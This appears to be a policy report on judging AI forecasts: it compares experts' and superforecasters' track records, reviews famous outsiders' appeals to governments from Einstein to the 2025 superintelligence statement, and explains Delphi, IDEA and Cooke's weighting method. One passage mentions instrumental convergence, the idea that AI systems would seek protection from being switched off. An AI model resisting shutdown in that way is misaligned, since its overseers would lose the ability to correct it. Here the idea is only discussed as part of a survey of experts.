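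Something similar happened in spring 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that models can complete by how long a human expert would need for them. The best model could then complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability, and the median expert in a survey predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

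Panellists are slowly raising their estimates of AI's impact. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated its likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

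The superforecasters, who in 2022 expected the slowest progress, now expect slightly faster progress than the experts on some questions. Their median date for AI that reliably completes eight-hour software tasks is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. They may have learned from their earlier mistake, but the institute can't yet show that the change has made them more accurate.

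### A Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous mathematical problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. In August and September that year, panellists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) estimated the probability that AI would solve another or substantially help to solve it. The median expert gave 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

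On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the problem of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed the proof.

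*Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that the institute won't pay until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. The panel's question requires credible reports from Clay that someone has found a solution, but not payment. If humans found the solution with AI's help, a majority of five expert mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably indispensable. Some panellists had nevertheless given low probabilities because the prize rules impose a two-year wait. They were predicting when Clay would pay, which matters much less to a government than what AI can do.

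Officials need to check exactly which events a forecast covers. In a June 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as restricting a release because Anthropic had already released the models.

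The Millennium result is another miss in the same direction, though it doesn't refute a 10% forecast, since about one in ten events given that chance should happen. It also favours the quarter of experts who had given at least a 50% chance by 2030. They assigned the outcome at least 2.5 times the probability that colleagues who said 20% did.

In explaining their forecasts, many experts cited Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year or a year and a half. Some of those with low forecasts dismissed such corporate announcements. A different company solved it first, after 20 months, but Hassabis's estimate was much closer than the median expert's. He was talking about work under way in his own laboratory, and an insider's word should count most for claims of that kind.

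Sceptics on the panel also had good arguments. One mathematician wrote that gifted teenagers can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon using known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. Others thought AI would need an entirely new design before it could produce deep new ideas. These panellists knew a great deal about mathematics or language models, but they still went wrong by arguing from past difficulty.

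Forecasters may have reacted too slowly even to the first success. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, as saying that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035" a week before the proof. Yudkowsky doesn't name the forecasters in that remark. If he is right, they kept that date for more than two months after AI had solved Navier–Stokes.

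### Surveys of machine-learning researchers

The panel is small compared with Katja Grace and colleagues' surveys of researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences. The 352 researchers who responded in 2016 gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance that, by about 2061, unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2022 survey moved that date one year earlier, to 2060, and the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, moved it another 13 years earlier, to 2047.

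ChatGPT appeared between the last two surveys and probably explains much of the jump. The 2023 survey also covered more conferences, so some of the change may reflect who answered. But if a field's forecast can move by thirteen years in a single year, officials shouldn't treat any one survey as settled knowledge.

The wording of the question matters even more. The 2023 survey also asked when machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the dates for tasks and occupations should be close, but the 50% date for occupations was 2116. A minister who heard only that figure might leave the problem to later generations. Researchers' answers also imply later dates when they are asked for the chance by a particular year rather than the year in which the chance reaches 50%.

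Murphy and colleagues point out two further weaknesses. People who answered the 2016 survey had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than those who didn't, and such researchers tended to expect human-level AI sooner. These surveys also didn't pay anyone for accuracy, so a researcher lost nothing by giving a careless or wishful answer.

Researchers also disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they may be unable to control. Most (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as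 resources and protection from being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

Field's survey shows that many people who build AI systems have not studied the arguments about losing control of them. Some unconcerned researchers might worry if they read more, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about the dangers, and knowing a movement's vocabulary doesn't show that its arguments are sound. Before citing an AI researcher's view on extinction, whether worried or not, a committee should find out whether the researcher has studied those arguments.

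### Slow specialists and bold outsiders

Specialists remain a better source than the general public. They did much better in the tournament, and the public's later dates for AI's progress on software tasks already look less accurate than the specialists' dates. But an official who adopts the specialists' median will probably expect technical milestones too late, because specialists underestimated the speed of progress on the tests of 2022, programming, the length of tasks AI can complete, and mathematics.

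All these misses involve tasks whose answers someone can check. Nobody has shown that the panel also expects change too late in jobs, drug sales or economic growth, which depend on customers, regulators and employers as well. The green-technology forecasts show that specialists can be far too optimistic about how quickly the world adopts a technology. Policymakers could therefore reasonably assume earlier dates than the panel's for checkable technical tasks and leave its forecasts of social effects unchanged.

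The best AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, so they may soon provide another check on claims about AI. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to other kinds of questions, such as how one event would change the chances of another. Legislators most need answers to questions of that kind, because they want to know what will happen if they pass a bill.

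The panel's underestimates don't show that a celebrity who predicted rapid progress was a better guide. Someone who expects every technology to arrive soon would have been right about the olympiad but wrong about cheap hydrogen. Suppose the panel gives a technical milestone a 20% chance and a famous outsider gives it 90%. An official who adopted the outsider's figure would be multiplying the panel's odds by 36. The panel's record might justify doubling the odds, which would raise the probability to 33%. It can't justify going all the way to 90%, because the panel's mistakes aren't evidence that this outsider knows anything.

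Company heads had far better information than any film star, but several of their boldest predicted dates passed without the event happening. Sceptical outsiders have done no better. Anyone who told Congress in 2025 that AI was about to stall was further from the truth than the panel's median expert. Even correctly predicting the olympiad medal does not make someone especially trustworthy on human extinction, because in the tournament, accuracy on one kind of question gave no information about the other.

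## Cases in which prominent outsiders influenced policy

Famous people have sometimes influenced governments on technical questions, whether or not their record justified it. The most often cited example is Albert Einstein's 1939 letter telling President Franklin Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. To compare it fairly with less flattering cases, it helps to ask the same questions about each: what the speaker knew, whose evidence supported the claim, what the government did next, and how the claim turned out.

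### Einstein's letter to Roosevelt

In 1939 Einstein was the most famous scientist in the world, but he did not work on uranium. *The Manhattan Project*, an official US history (Gosling 2010), recounts that earlier that decade he had compared splitting atoms by bombardment to shooting in the dark at scarce birds. In July 1939, about six months after news spread that chemists in Berlin had split uranium, the physicists Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner visited him on Long Island and explained that each splitting atom might release neutrons that would split others, in a chain reaction. Einstein said he had never thought of that. He could follow the reasoning, as few outsiders could have, but he was relying on experiments done by other people.

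Einstein was open about his sources. He began *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939) by crediting Szilard and Enrico Fermi, whose work he had seen in manuscript. In *Einstein's Second Letter to President Roosevelt* (1945), he wrote that he had acted on Szilard's judgment as well as his own. A careful reader in the White House could therefore tell that the evidence came from Szilard and Fermi, and avoid counting Einstein's letter as additional evidence.

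Einstein also distinguished what he thought likely from what he thought possible. He expected a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium in the near future, but called a powerful new kind of bomb much less certain. He thought such a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft and have to be carried by ship. He asked Roosevelt to appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore and help university laboratories find money, from private donors if necessary. He did not ask for a programme to build a bomb.

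Specialists had already approached the government without Einstein. In March 1939, a Columbia University colleague arranged for Fermi, who had won the Nobel Prize in Physics the year before, to meet Navy Department officials. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's own account of the bomb project, the officials only expressed interest and asked to hear more later.

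Einstein's letter reached Roosevelt on 11 October 1939 through Alexander Sachs, an economist and an old friend of the president. Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about the cost, but Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next morning. On 21 October a new Uranium Committee met under Lyman Briggs, who ran the National Bureau of Standards. The committee heard from Szilard and Wigner, whose evidence Einstein had passed on, and the discussion seems to have followed a memorandum by Szilard.

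It spent very little on what they told it. The table follows the money, using figures from Smyth and Gosling.

| Date | Decision or estimate | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | First army and navy money, for materials | $6,000 |
| November 1940 | Contract for experiments at Columbia | $40,000 |
| July 1941 | Appropriation after a scientific review | $267,000 |
| November 1941 | Estimated cost of separating enough uranium for a bomb | $50–100 million |

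By November 1941 the government had approved about $300,000 for uranium research in total. It had approved several million for a single radar laboratory.

### The British report that changed the scale

In spring 1940 Britain asked a group of physicists, code-named the MAUD Committee, to find out whether an atomic bomb was feasible. The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that its members had started with more scepticism than belief. Their report answered questions that Einstein had left open. They concluded that about ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily, would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years.

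Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, had been waiting for something as definite as the British report. In May 1941 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences had told him not to expect a bomb before 1945, and in July a follow-up panel could promise no immediate applications. A draft of the British report reached him a few days later. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes the British report's influence to its concrete plans and to the respect that Bush, his colleague James Conant and Roosevelt had for the scientists who wrote it. Reputation therefore helped the specialists too, but they were known for their work in the relevant physics.

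Bush took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible on research and to come back for permission before building anything. Bush had meanwhile asked a third Academy panel how much uranium a bomb would need and how much damage it would do. The panel had not seen the British review, as Smyth points out, so its conclusion that a bomb would work was independent confirmation. It put the necessary amount of uranium-235 between 2 and 100 kilograms, a wide range because nobody yet had enough of the material to measure. Roosevelt gave his approval in January 1942, six weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

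The British physicists were right that a bomb could be built but wrong about when. The first test came in July 1945, four years after their report. The Academy panel's estimate of "not before 1945" was more accurate, but only because the government went ahead despite the panel's discouraging advice. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that the United States would have had a bomb in the summer of 1945 if the project had stayed where the Uranium Committee left it.

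Einstein's claims also had a mixed record. He was right about the physics. He also believed that the German government was actively supporting atomic research, and Roosevelt approved the American work because he could not risk Hitler being the only one with an atomic bomb. But Germany was little closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the start. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing if he had known this.

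### Did fame win the inquiry and specialists the programme?

The dates fit that reading quite well. Fermi knew more about uranium than Einstein did, but the navy only heard him out politely, while Einstein's letter led to the creation of a committee. That committee spent small sums for almost two years, until a group of specialists estimated how much uranium a bomb would need, how to make one and when it could be ready.

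But Einstein's name was one of several things that changed between March and October 1939. Germany had invaded Poland, and the request went to the president instead of the navy. Sachs, a friend of the president, delivered it in person and came back when his first attempt failed. He might have done as well with a letter from Fermi. Wellerstein adds that Roosevelt had heard about fission before the letter came and that something like the Uranium Committee might have started anyway. *Dawn of a Thousand Sun* takes the more traditional view that the letter set off a slow chain of events that ended in the Manhattan Project. The two accounts can agree on the order of events because their dispute is about what would have happened without the letter.

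The small budget is also weaker evidence than it looks. Roosevelt gave Einstein roughly what he had asked for, so the $6,000 isn't proof that a famous name can win no more than an inquiry. The British report was only one of several influences. France had fallen, American researchers had found a second possible bomb material in plutonium, and the country was at war when Roosevelt gave final approval. The reading is still a plausible account of one case, and its second half is better supported because Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt.

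An inquiry can also delay action. Einstein's name helped to create the Uranium Committee, but having a committee let the government feel that it had dealt with the matter. In 1941 Ernest Lawrence, who ran the main American laboratory for nuclear physics, complained that the committee was moving too slowly, and Bush came to agree. It took pressure from Lawrence and other physicists to make the committee useful.

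### Frederick Seitz on tobacco and the climate

Frederick Seitz was a distinguished solid-state physicist who had led both the National Academy of Sciences and Rockefeller University. He later became the principal scientific adviser to a $45 million medical research programme run by the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, according to DeSmog's *Frederick Seitz (Deceased)*, a profile by a group that campaigns against climate denial. The Parrot and the Igloo's *Philosophers and Priests*, the source notes to a book on the subject, puts his pay at $585,000. Seitz also campaigned against regulating tobacco smoke. His training in physics did not cover the effects of smoke on the lungs, and the doctors who had studied them were right. The industry's campaign delayed regulation for decades, but it involved so many people that nobody can say how much difference his name made.

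His influence on climate policy is easier to trace. The George C. Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank that he helped to found, published several pamphlets against regulating greenhouse gases between 1989 and 1992. The American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026) describes them as anonymous reports that came with Seitz's endorsement. The most important one blamed recent warming on the sun and predicted that the planet would cool markedly as solar activity declined, but the planet kept warming. A few reputable meteorologists supported the pamphlets, and some of the uncertainties they described were real, but Seitz had no expertise in climate science. The institute's *Are Human Activities Causing Global Warming?* identifies Seitz, its chairman, by his two former presidencies, which would impress most readers without telling them that he lacked this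 expertise.

Robert Jastrow, another founder of the institute, wrote in a February 1991 letter that scientists generally held the institute's report responsible for the administration's opposition to carbon taxes. Scepticwatch (2013), a blog, reproduces the letter from the book *Merchants of Doubt*. Jastrow was writing as the head of a think tank to a vice-president of the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry lobby, so he had good reason to exaggerate his think tank's influence. But the American Institute of Physics also concludes that the reports strongly influenced President George H.W. Bush's administration.

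The White House had other reasons to do nothing, though. Weart (2018), in *Government*, describes a chief of staff, John Sununu, who vigorously opposed whatever environmentalists proposed, and an industry coalition that lobbied officials in person. A White House memorandum that became public by mistake recommended raising "the many uncertainties" about the climate. An administration that wanted to emphasize uncertainties would have welcomed Seitz's reports even if they changed nobody's mind. The reports probably made inaction easier to defend rather than causing it.

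In 1998 Seitz sent scientists a petition against the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty on greenhouse gases that governments had agreed to the previous December. He signed the covering letter, *Research Review of Global Warming Evidence*, as a past president of the National Academy of Sciences, and enclosed a manuscript in almost the same format as articles in the Academy's journal. That April, the Academy's council disowned the petition in its *Statement of the Council of the NAS Regarding Global Change Petition* (1998). The council said that no peer-reviewed journal had published the manuscript and cited its own earlier study, which had found global warming enough of a threat to justify prompt action.

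Before the Kyoto conference met, the Senate voted 95–0 to reject any treaty that set no limits for developing countries. President Bill Clinton never submitted the protocol to the Senate. The petition came too late to explain the vote, though it may have hardened opinions.

Seitz may well have been sincere. He and his colleagues had long believed that the political left threatened scientific and technological progress. In an article she introduces in *New Paper on Climate Contrarians by Myanna Lahsen* (Pielke, 2008), Lahsen argues that their motives were more complicated than most accounts allow. An official would have found the problem by asking what Seitz had worked on, but might have missed it by looking only for payments from oil companies.

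Seitz differed from Einstein mainly in what he wanted the government to do with the specialists. Einstein asked Roosevelt to talk to them when hardly anyone in government was doing so, while Seitz gave officials a reason to disregard them after they had reported. In 1990 an international panel of climate scientists flatly contradicted the arguments of Seitz's side, but senior officials continued to prefer the minority view.

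### Carl Sagan and nuclear winter

The astronomer Carl Sagan was only partly an outsider. He had studied the atmospheres of other planets, and Weart calls him a respectable atmospheric scientist, though he was far more famous for explaining astronomy to the public. On 31 October 1983 he was the leading spokesman for a group of scientists who announced that a nuclear war could bring on a "nuclear winter". They said soot from burning cities would block the sun, and the cold and darkness might threaten humanity's survival. According to the American Institute of Physics, the group had the frankly political aim of strengthening the movement for cutting nuclear arsenals.

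Sagan had helped produce the evidence himself, but it came from a simple model that treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds or the oceans' warmth. In the model's main scenario, temperatures inland fell far below freezing for weeks. Within three years, climate scientists using a three-dimensional model predicted much milder cooling, which they compared to autumn. More recent models have again produced severe cooling, and specialists still disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to stay in the air. The basic mechanism has held up, but the forecast Sagan presented publicly was much less certain than it sounded.

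The Reagan administration attacked its critics, and government scientists who co-wrote the study felt pressure to keep quiet. Congress ordered the Pentagon to examine the question, and in 1985 the Pentagon accepted that a nuclear winter was possible but argued that this supported its existing policies, including missile defence. Mikhail Gorbachev said many years later that the models had been a great stimulus to him in seeking disarmament. His statement is the best evidence that the warning affected policy, but it is a politician's recollection of his own motives, and the Soviet Union also had pressing economic reasons to spend less on weapons.

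From the outset, people's opinions of the predictions usually followed their views on disarmament. An endorsement that predictable is about as likely whether the prediction is true or false, so it provides little evidence that the prediction is true.

Sagan's fame also led him to testify about the greenhouse effect in 1984. Al Gore, then a congressman, called him because he would attract more television cameras than full-time researchers would. Most specialists would have endorsed the message the public got. But Sagan was wrong when he warned on television in January 1991 that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt farming across much of South Asia. The wells burned for months, but little of the smoke rose high enough to spread that far, and Sagan later listed the prediction among his mistakes.

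### The 2023 statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but also the musician Grimes and many academics from other fields. The statement was useful as proof that leading specialists took the danger seriously, which many officials had doubted. But it included no probability, date or evidence, so officials had no claim about the size of the danger that they could check.

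António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, responded thirteen days later, at a press conference on 12 June. He said that alarm bells about AI were deafening and loudest from the developers who had designed it. He added, "We must take those warnings seriously." He was clearly referring to the statement, so it almost certainly influenced what he said. He was relying on the specialists among the signatories, not the celebrities.

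Guterres said the scientists had declared AI an existential threat on a par with the risk of nuclear war. Their statement named nuclear war as another risk that deserves priority, but didn't say the two risks were equally large. Many signatories might have accepted his version, but a government that used it to divide money between reducing AI risk and reducing nuclear risk would have relied on a comparison the statement did not make.

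Guterres also spoke of setting up an advisory body on AI and welcomed the idea of an international agency like the one for atomic energy. He appointed the advisory body that October. The May 2023 statement didn't give him the idea, since he had announced his intention to create such a body in June 2020, but it may have helped him to get it started or to attract better members.

Britain's summit on AI safety raises the same difficulty. On 24 May 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and they discussed existential threats, among other subjects. All three then signed the statement, and Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement. The same few people may have prompted both, at a time when ChatGPT had made governments think about AI. Those people were specialists on their own systems and had commercial interests in how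 governments would regulate them, so the summit is weak evidence that outsiders' fame moves policy.

### The 2025 statement and Sanders's bill

The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation led by the physicist Max Tegmark, published a more demanding statement on 22 October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, signed it. So did Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the entrepreneur Richard Branson, the musician will.i.am and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Signatories from politics ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama.

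Bannon and Rice agree on very little, but neither studies AI, so their agreement here is weak evidence about it. Their signatures are better evidence that the issue could attract support from both parties. The statement also relied on the fact that leading companies were openly trying to build superintelligence within about a decade, rather than on a forecast that they would succeed. Anyone could confirm the companies' goals without trusting the signatories. Only some of the signatories could help answer whether the companies will succeed and whether the result would be dangerous.

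No national government has enacted the ban, but Senator Bernie Sanders has sponsored a bill to outlaw superintelligence. He is himself a prominent outsider, best known for his views on inequality and health care, and his bill is the clearest case in 2026 of an outsider's alarm reaching a legislature.

The evidence behind it comes from other people. Sanders appeared with Hinton at Georgetown University in November 2025, less than a month after the statement. Tegmark, whose institute had organised the statement, spoke at Sanders's private Senate briefing in September 2026, so the two proposals have a direct personal connection. Both would also forbid superintelligence and make other work or its resumption depend on safety. But that is a natural design for anyone who fears the technology, so the resemblance doesn't prove that Sanders's staff worked from the statement. Sanders called the September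 briefing himself, so it can't have been what convinced him.

A bill is also a poor measure of influence, because a senator can introduce one without persuading anyone, whereas Einstein had to persuade a president before anything happened. Congress has not passed Sanders's bill. If the new Congress does, historians will have to weigh the influence of the celebrities' signatures against that of Hinton's testimony, the opinion polls and the behaviour of the AI systems. Nobody can say yet how the claim will turn out.

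In 1939, Roosevelt responded to a warning with an inquiry. He approved a full programme later, after specialists had told him how a bomb would work and what it would cost. Sanders is asking his colleagues to go straight from a warning to a binding ban on superintelligence. Supporters can correctly reply that researchers have studied the danger for years and that Bush, too, went to Roosevelt before his last review was finished. But Bush brought the president estimates that a second panel was checking. The equivalent for AI would be an independent finding on how close companies are to superintelligence and whether a ban would stop them.

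### The trouble with famous cases

Most of these cases are famous because something came of them. People remember Einstein's letter because the bomb worked, and they remember Fermi's fruitless visit to the navy mainly as a detail in the same story. The government also promoted Einstein's part by slipping copies of the letter into many early copies of Smyth's report. Wellerstein suggests this was a kind of self-justification, since few people would argue with a well-known pacifist who had thought the bomb necessary.

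Some appeals by prominent people would appear to succeed even if fame had no effect. Suppose prominent people make 200 appeals to governments, and officials would have done what was asked in 5% of cases anyway. Governments would then act as requested after ten of the appeals, and anyone who saw only those ten would conclude that governments listen to famous people. A better study would start from a complete list, such as every public appeal by Nobel laureates in a given decade. Readers who didn't know the outcomes would rate the evidence behind each appeal, and researchers would then compare how governments responded to these appeals and to similar requests from unknown specialists.

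Even that would not show what a particular government would have done otherwise. Wellerstein calls it "kind of a silly question" to ask whether the bomb would have come without Einstein, because changing one event in history changes others unpredictably, though he then gives a sensible answer. The best substitute is a record from the time of what officials knew and why they acted. Roosevelt left little such record. When he approved the atomic project in January 1942, he returned Bush's report with a handwritten note that said "OK" and advised Bush to keep it in his own safe.

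## Methods for combining expert judgements

In 1941 an American panel independently confirmed the British findings on the atomic bomb for Vannevar Bush. Governments can now get independent judgments routinely through *structured expert elicitation*, a fixed procedure for collecting, testing and combining experts' numerical estimates. Famous people may take part, but their fame doesn't count towards the result.

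### Delphi and IDEA

In the Delphi method, a coordinator puts the same question to each expert privately, then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and lets them revise their own. After two or more rounds, the coordinator combines the final answers. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces the method to a 1963 paper by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions a review of 13 Delphi studies from 2014 to 2024 on the future of AI.

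Anonymity removes the main way a famous participant can sway a group, because nobody knows who gave which answer. But people may still move their answers towards the middle of the group without having learned anything, and nobody checks whether any of them is good at such questions.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi. It grew out of requests from the Australian government for better decisions on biosecurity, as Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. It has four steps:

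1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible figure, a highest plausible figure and a best guess, in that order. For a quantity, she also says how sure she is that the truth lies in her range. Giving the extremes first stops her from fixing on her best guess too early.
2. **Discuss.** The experts see one another's figures and argue about evidence and wording with a facilitator's help. They don't have to agree.
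3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second set of figures.
4. **Aggregate.** An analyst combines these by a mathematical rule, such as taking the average.

Preparation takes between two weeks and four months, and a round of up to 20 or 30 questions takes another two to six weeks. A committee could therefore run the exercise between hearings.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method on 14 outcomes at the Great Barrier Reef that nobody could yet observe, such as the number of stranded turtles. They assigned 76 people, working under code names, to eight groups. The pooled judgments were almost always better than individual ones, and the second round improved on the first. They also review earlier research in which years of experience and colleagues' recommendations often failed to predict who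 would judge well under uncertainty, which suggests that television producers are unlikely to identify good judges either.

A pilot on AI ran into more problems. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked security experts how much a language model would help criminals create malware, given the hardest hacking puzzle it could solve. Starting from a 25% chance of success without AI, the experts estimated 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole set of puzzles. But only seven of the twenty people invited answered every question, and the researchers had to discard the answers of two participants who had misread what they were estimating. The experts had 15 minutes per question, including five for discussion, which was probably too little to catch such mistakes.

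### Cooke's classical model

The basic forms of Delphi and IDEA weight every expert equally. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a method that gives more weight to people who have shown they can judge uncertainty. Governments have used it for nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions, and *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) applied it to the cost of food.

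Before answering the main questions, each expert answers *seed questions*. The analyst knows the answers to these, or soon will, but the expert doesn't. In the food study, the seed questions were about past price changes. For each question, the expert gives a low figure that she thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, a median, and a high figure that she thinks has a 5% chance of being too low. If she judges uncertainty well, about 5% of the true values will fall below her low figures, 45% between her low figures and medians, 45% between her medians and high figures, and 5% above her high figures.

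*Statistical accuracy* measures how well her results fit that pattern. For N seed questions, the analyst calculates

*T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)*

where *p* is each expected share, *s* is the share that occurred, and Σ means adding up the four parts. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would get a T at least this large by bad luck, which the analyst reads from a standard statistical distribution (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). A score near 1 is excellent, and one below 0.05 suggests that the expert's ranges can't be trusted.

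*Informativeness* measures how narrow her ranges are compared with the whole span of plausible values. Someone who says that a percentage lies between 5 and 95 will seldom be wrong, but is no help to anyone. Her weight is proportional to

*statistical accuracy × informativeness*

and falls to zero if her accuracy is below a cut-off that the analyst chooses to give the pool the best score.

Suppose a committee wants to know what share of a fixed set of research projects AI will complete unaided by the end of 2028. It recruits a famous film director, a machine-learning researcher and a trained forecaster, and gives them ten seed questions with answers between 0% and 100%. The director is confident, so his ranges are only 4 points wide, such as 48 to 52. The researcher's ranges are 20 points wide and the forecaster's are 40. The informativeness scores below are calculated as if every range centred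 on 50.

| | Director | Researcher | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values below low figure | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Between low figure and median | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Between median and high figure | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Above high figure | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.002 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Informativeness | 2.58 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Weight | 0.6% | 37.8% | 61.6% |
| Chance that AI completes over half the projects | 95% | 40% | 20% |

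Equal weights would give a 52% chance that AI completes more than half the projects, while Cooke's weights give 28%. The director's ranges are nearly five times as informative as the forecaster's, but his accuracy score is more than 400 times lower, so he gets very little weight. The calculation uses neither his fame nor the researcher's professorship. If he had given wider ranges that contained the true values as often as the forecaster's did, he would have received the same weight.

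The gap between the other two is much less secure. If one of the true values above the researcher's range had fallen inside it, her weight would have risen from 38% to 55%, the largest of the three. The same change would have raised the director's weight only to about 5%. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, warn against reading much into differences between good scores, and recommend at least 15 seed questions rather than the eight to ten Cooke originally suggested. Other critics want far more. Bolger and Rowe, cited in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments, which is more than any minister could ask for. With ten or fifteen questions, the method can identify very poor judges but can't rank the good ones.

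Many specialists are very poor judges. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in older studies scored below 0.05 for statistical accuracy, compared with 6.7% of the combined judgements from such panels.

### Tests of the weights

Early comparisons favoured Cooke's weights in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that these comparisons scored the method with its own formula, on the same seed questions used to set the weights. A fair test needs different questions, but the true answers to the questions that matter seldom arrive in time, so researchers hold back some of the seed questions and test the weights on those.

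The decision analyst Robert Clemen compared the weighted pool with the equally weighted one by holding back one question at a time. The weighted pool did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for it across 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40.

Colson and Cooke (2017) reply in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that testing weights by holding back one result at a time is biased against weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five of each. The two experts deserve equal weight, and their pooled forecast correctly gives heads a 50% chance. If one of the tails is held back, the remaining tosses favour the first expert, who gets four fifths of the weight, so the pooled forecast gives the missing tail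 a chance of only 32%. Holding back any toss shifts weight towards the expert who gave its outcome the lower probability.

Colson and Cooke set the experts' weights using 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. The weighted pools scored higher than equally weighted pools in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and the weighted pools scored higher in 42. On average, the weighted pools' combined score was 1.63 times that of equal weighting.

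That gain came entirely from narrower ranges. The weighted pools were slightly less statistically accurate than the equal ones (0.43 against 0.54). The performance measure is still Cooke's own, and he is an author of both papers. A more neutral measure is which pool's median lies closer to the truth. Colson and Cooke cite an earlier analysis in which the weighted pool's median was closer in 74% of 75 million held-out predictions, though these all came from reshuffling 62 studies.

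Weighting also makes sense only if some people are consistently better than others. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times. The real panel's average accuracy ranked in the top 5% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if differences in skill were only noise. They estimate that noise could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels, and a committee can't know beforehand whether its own panel is one of them.

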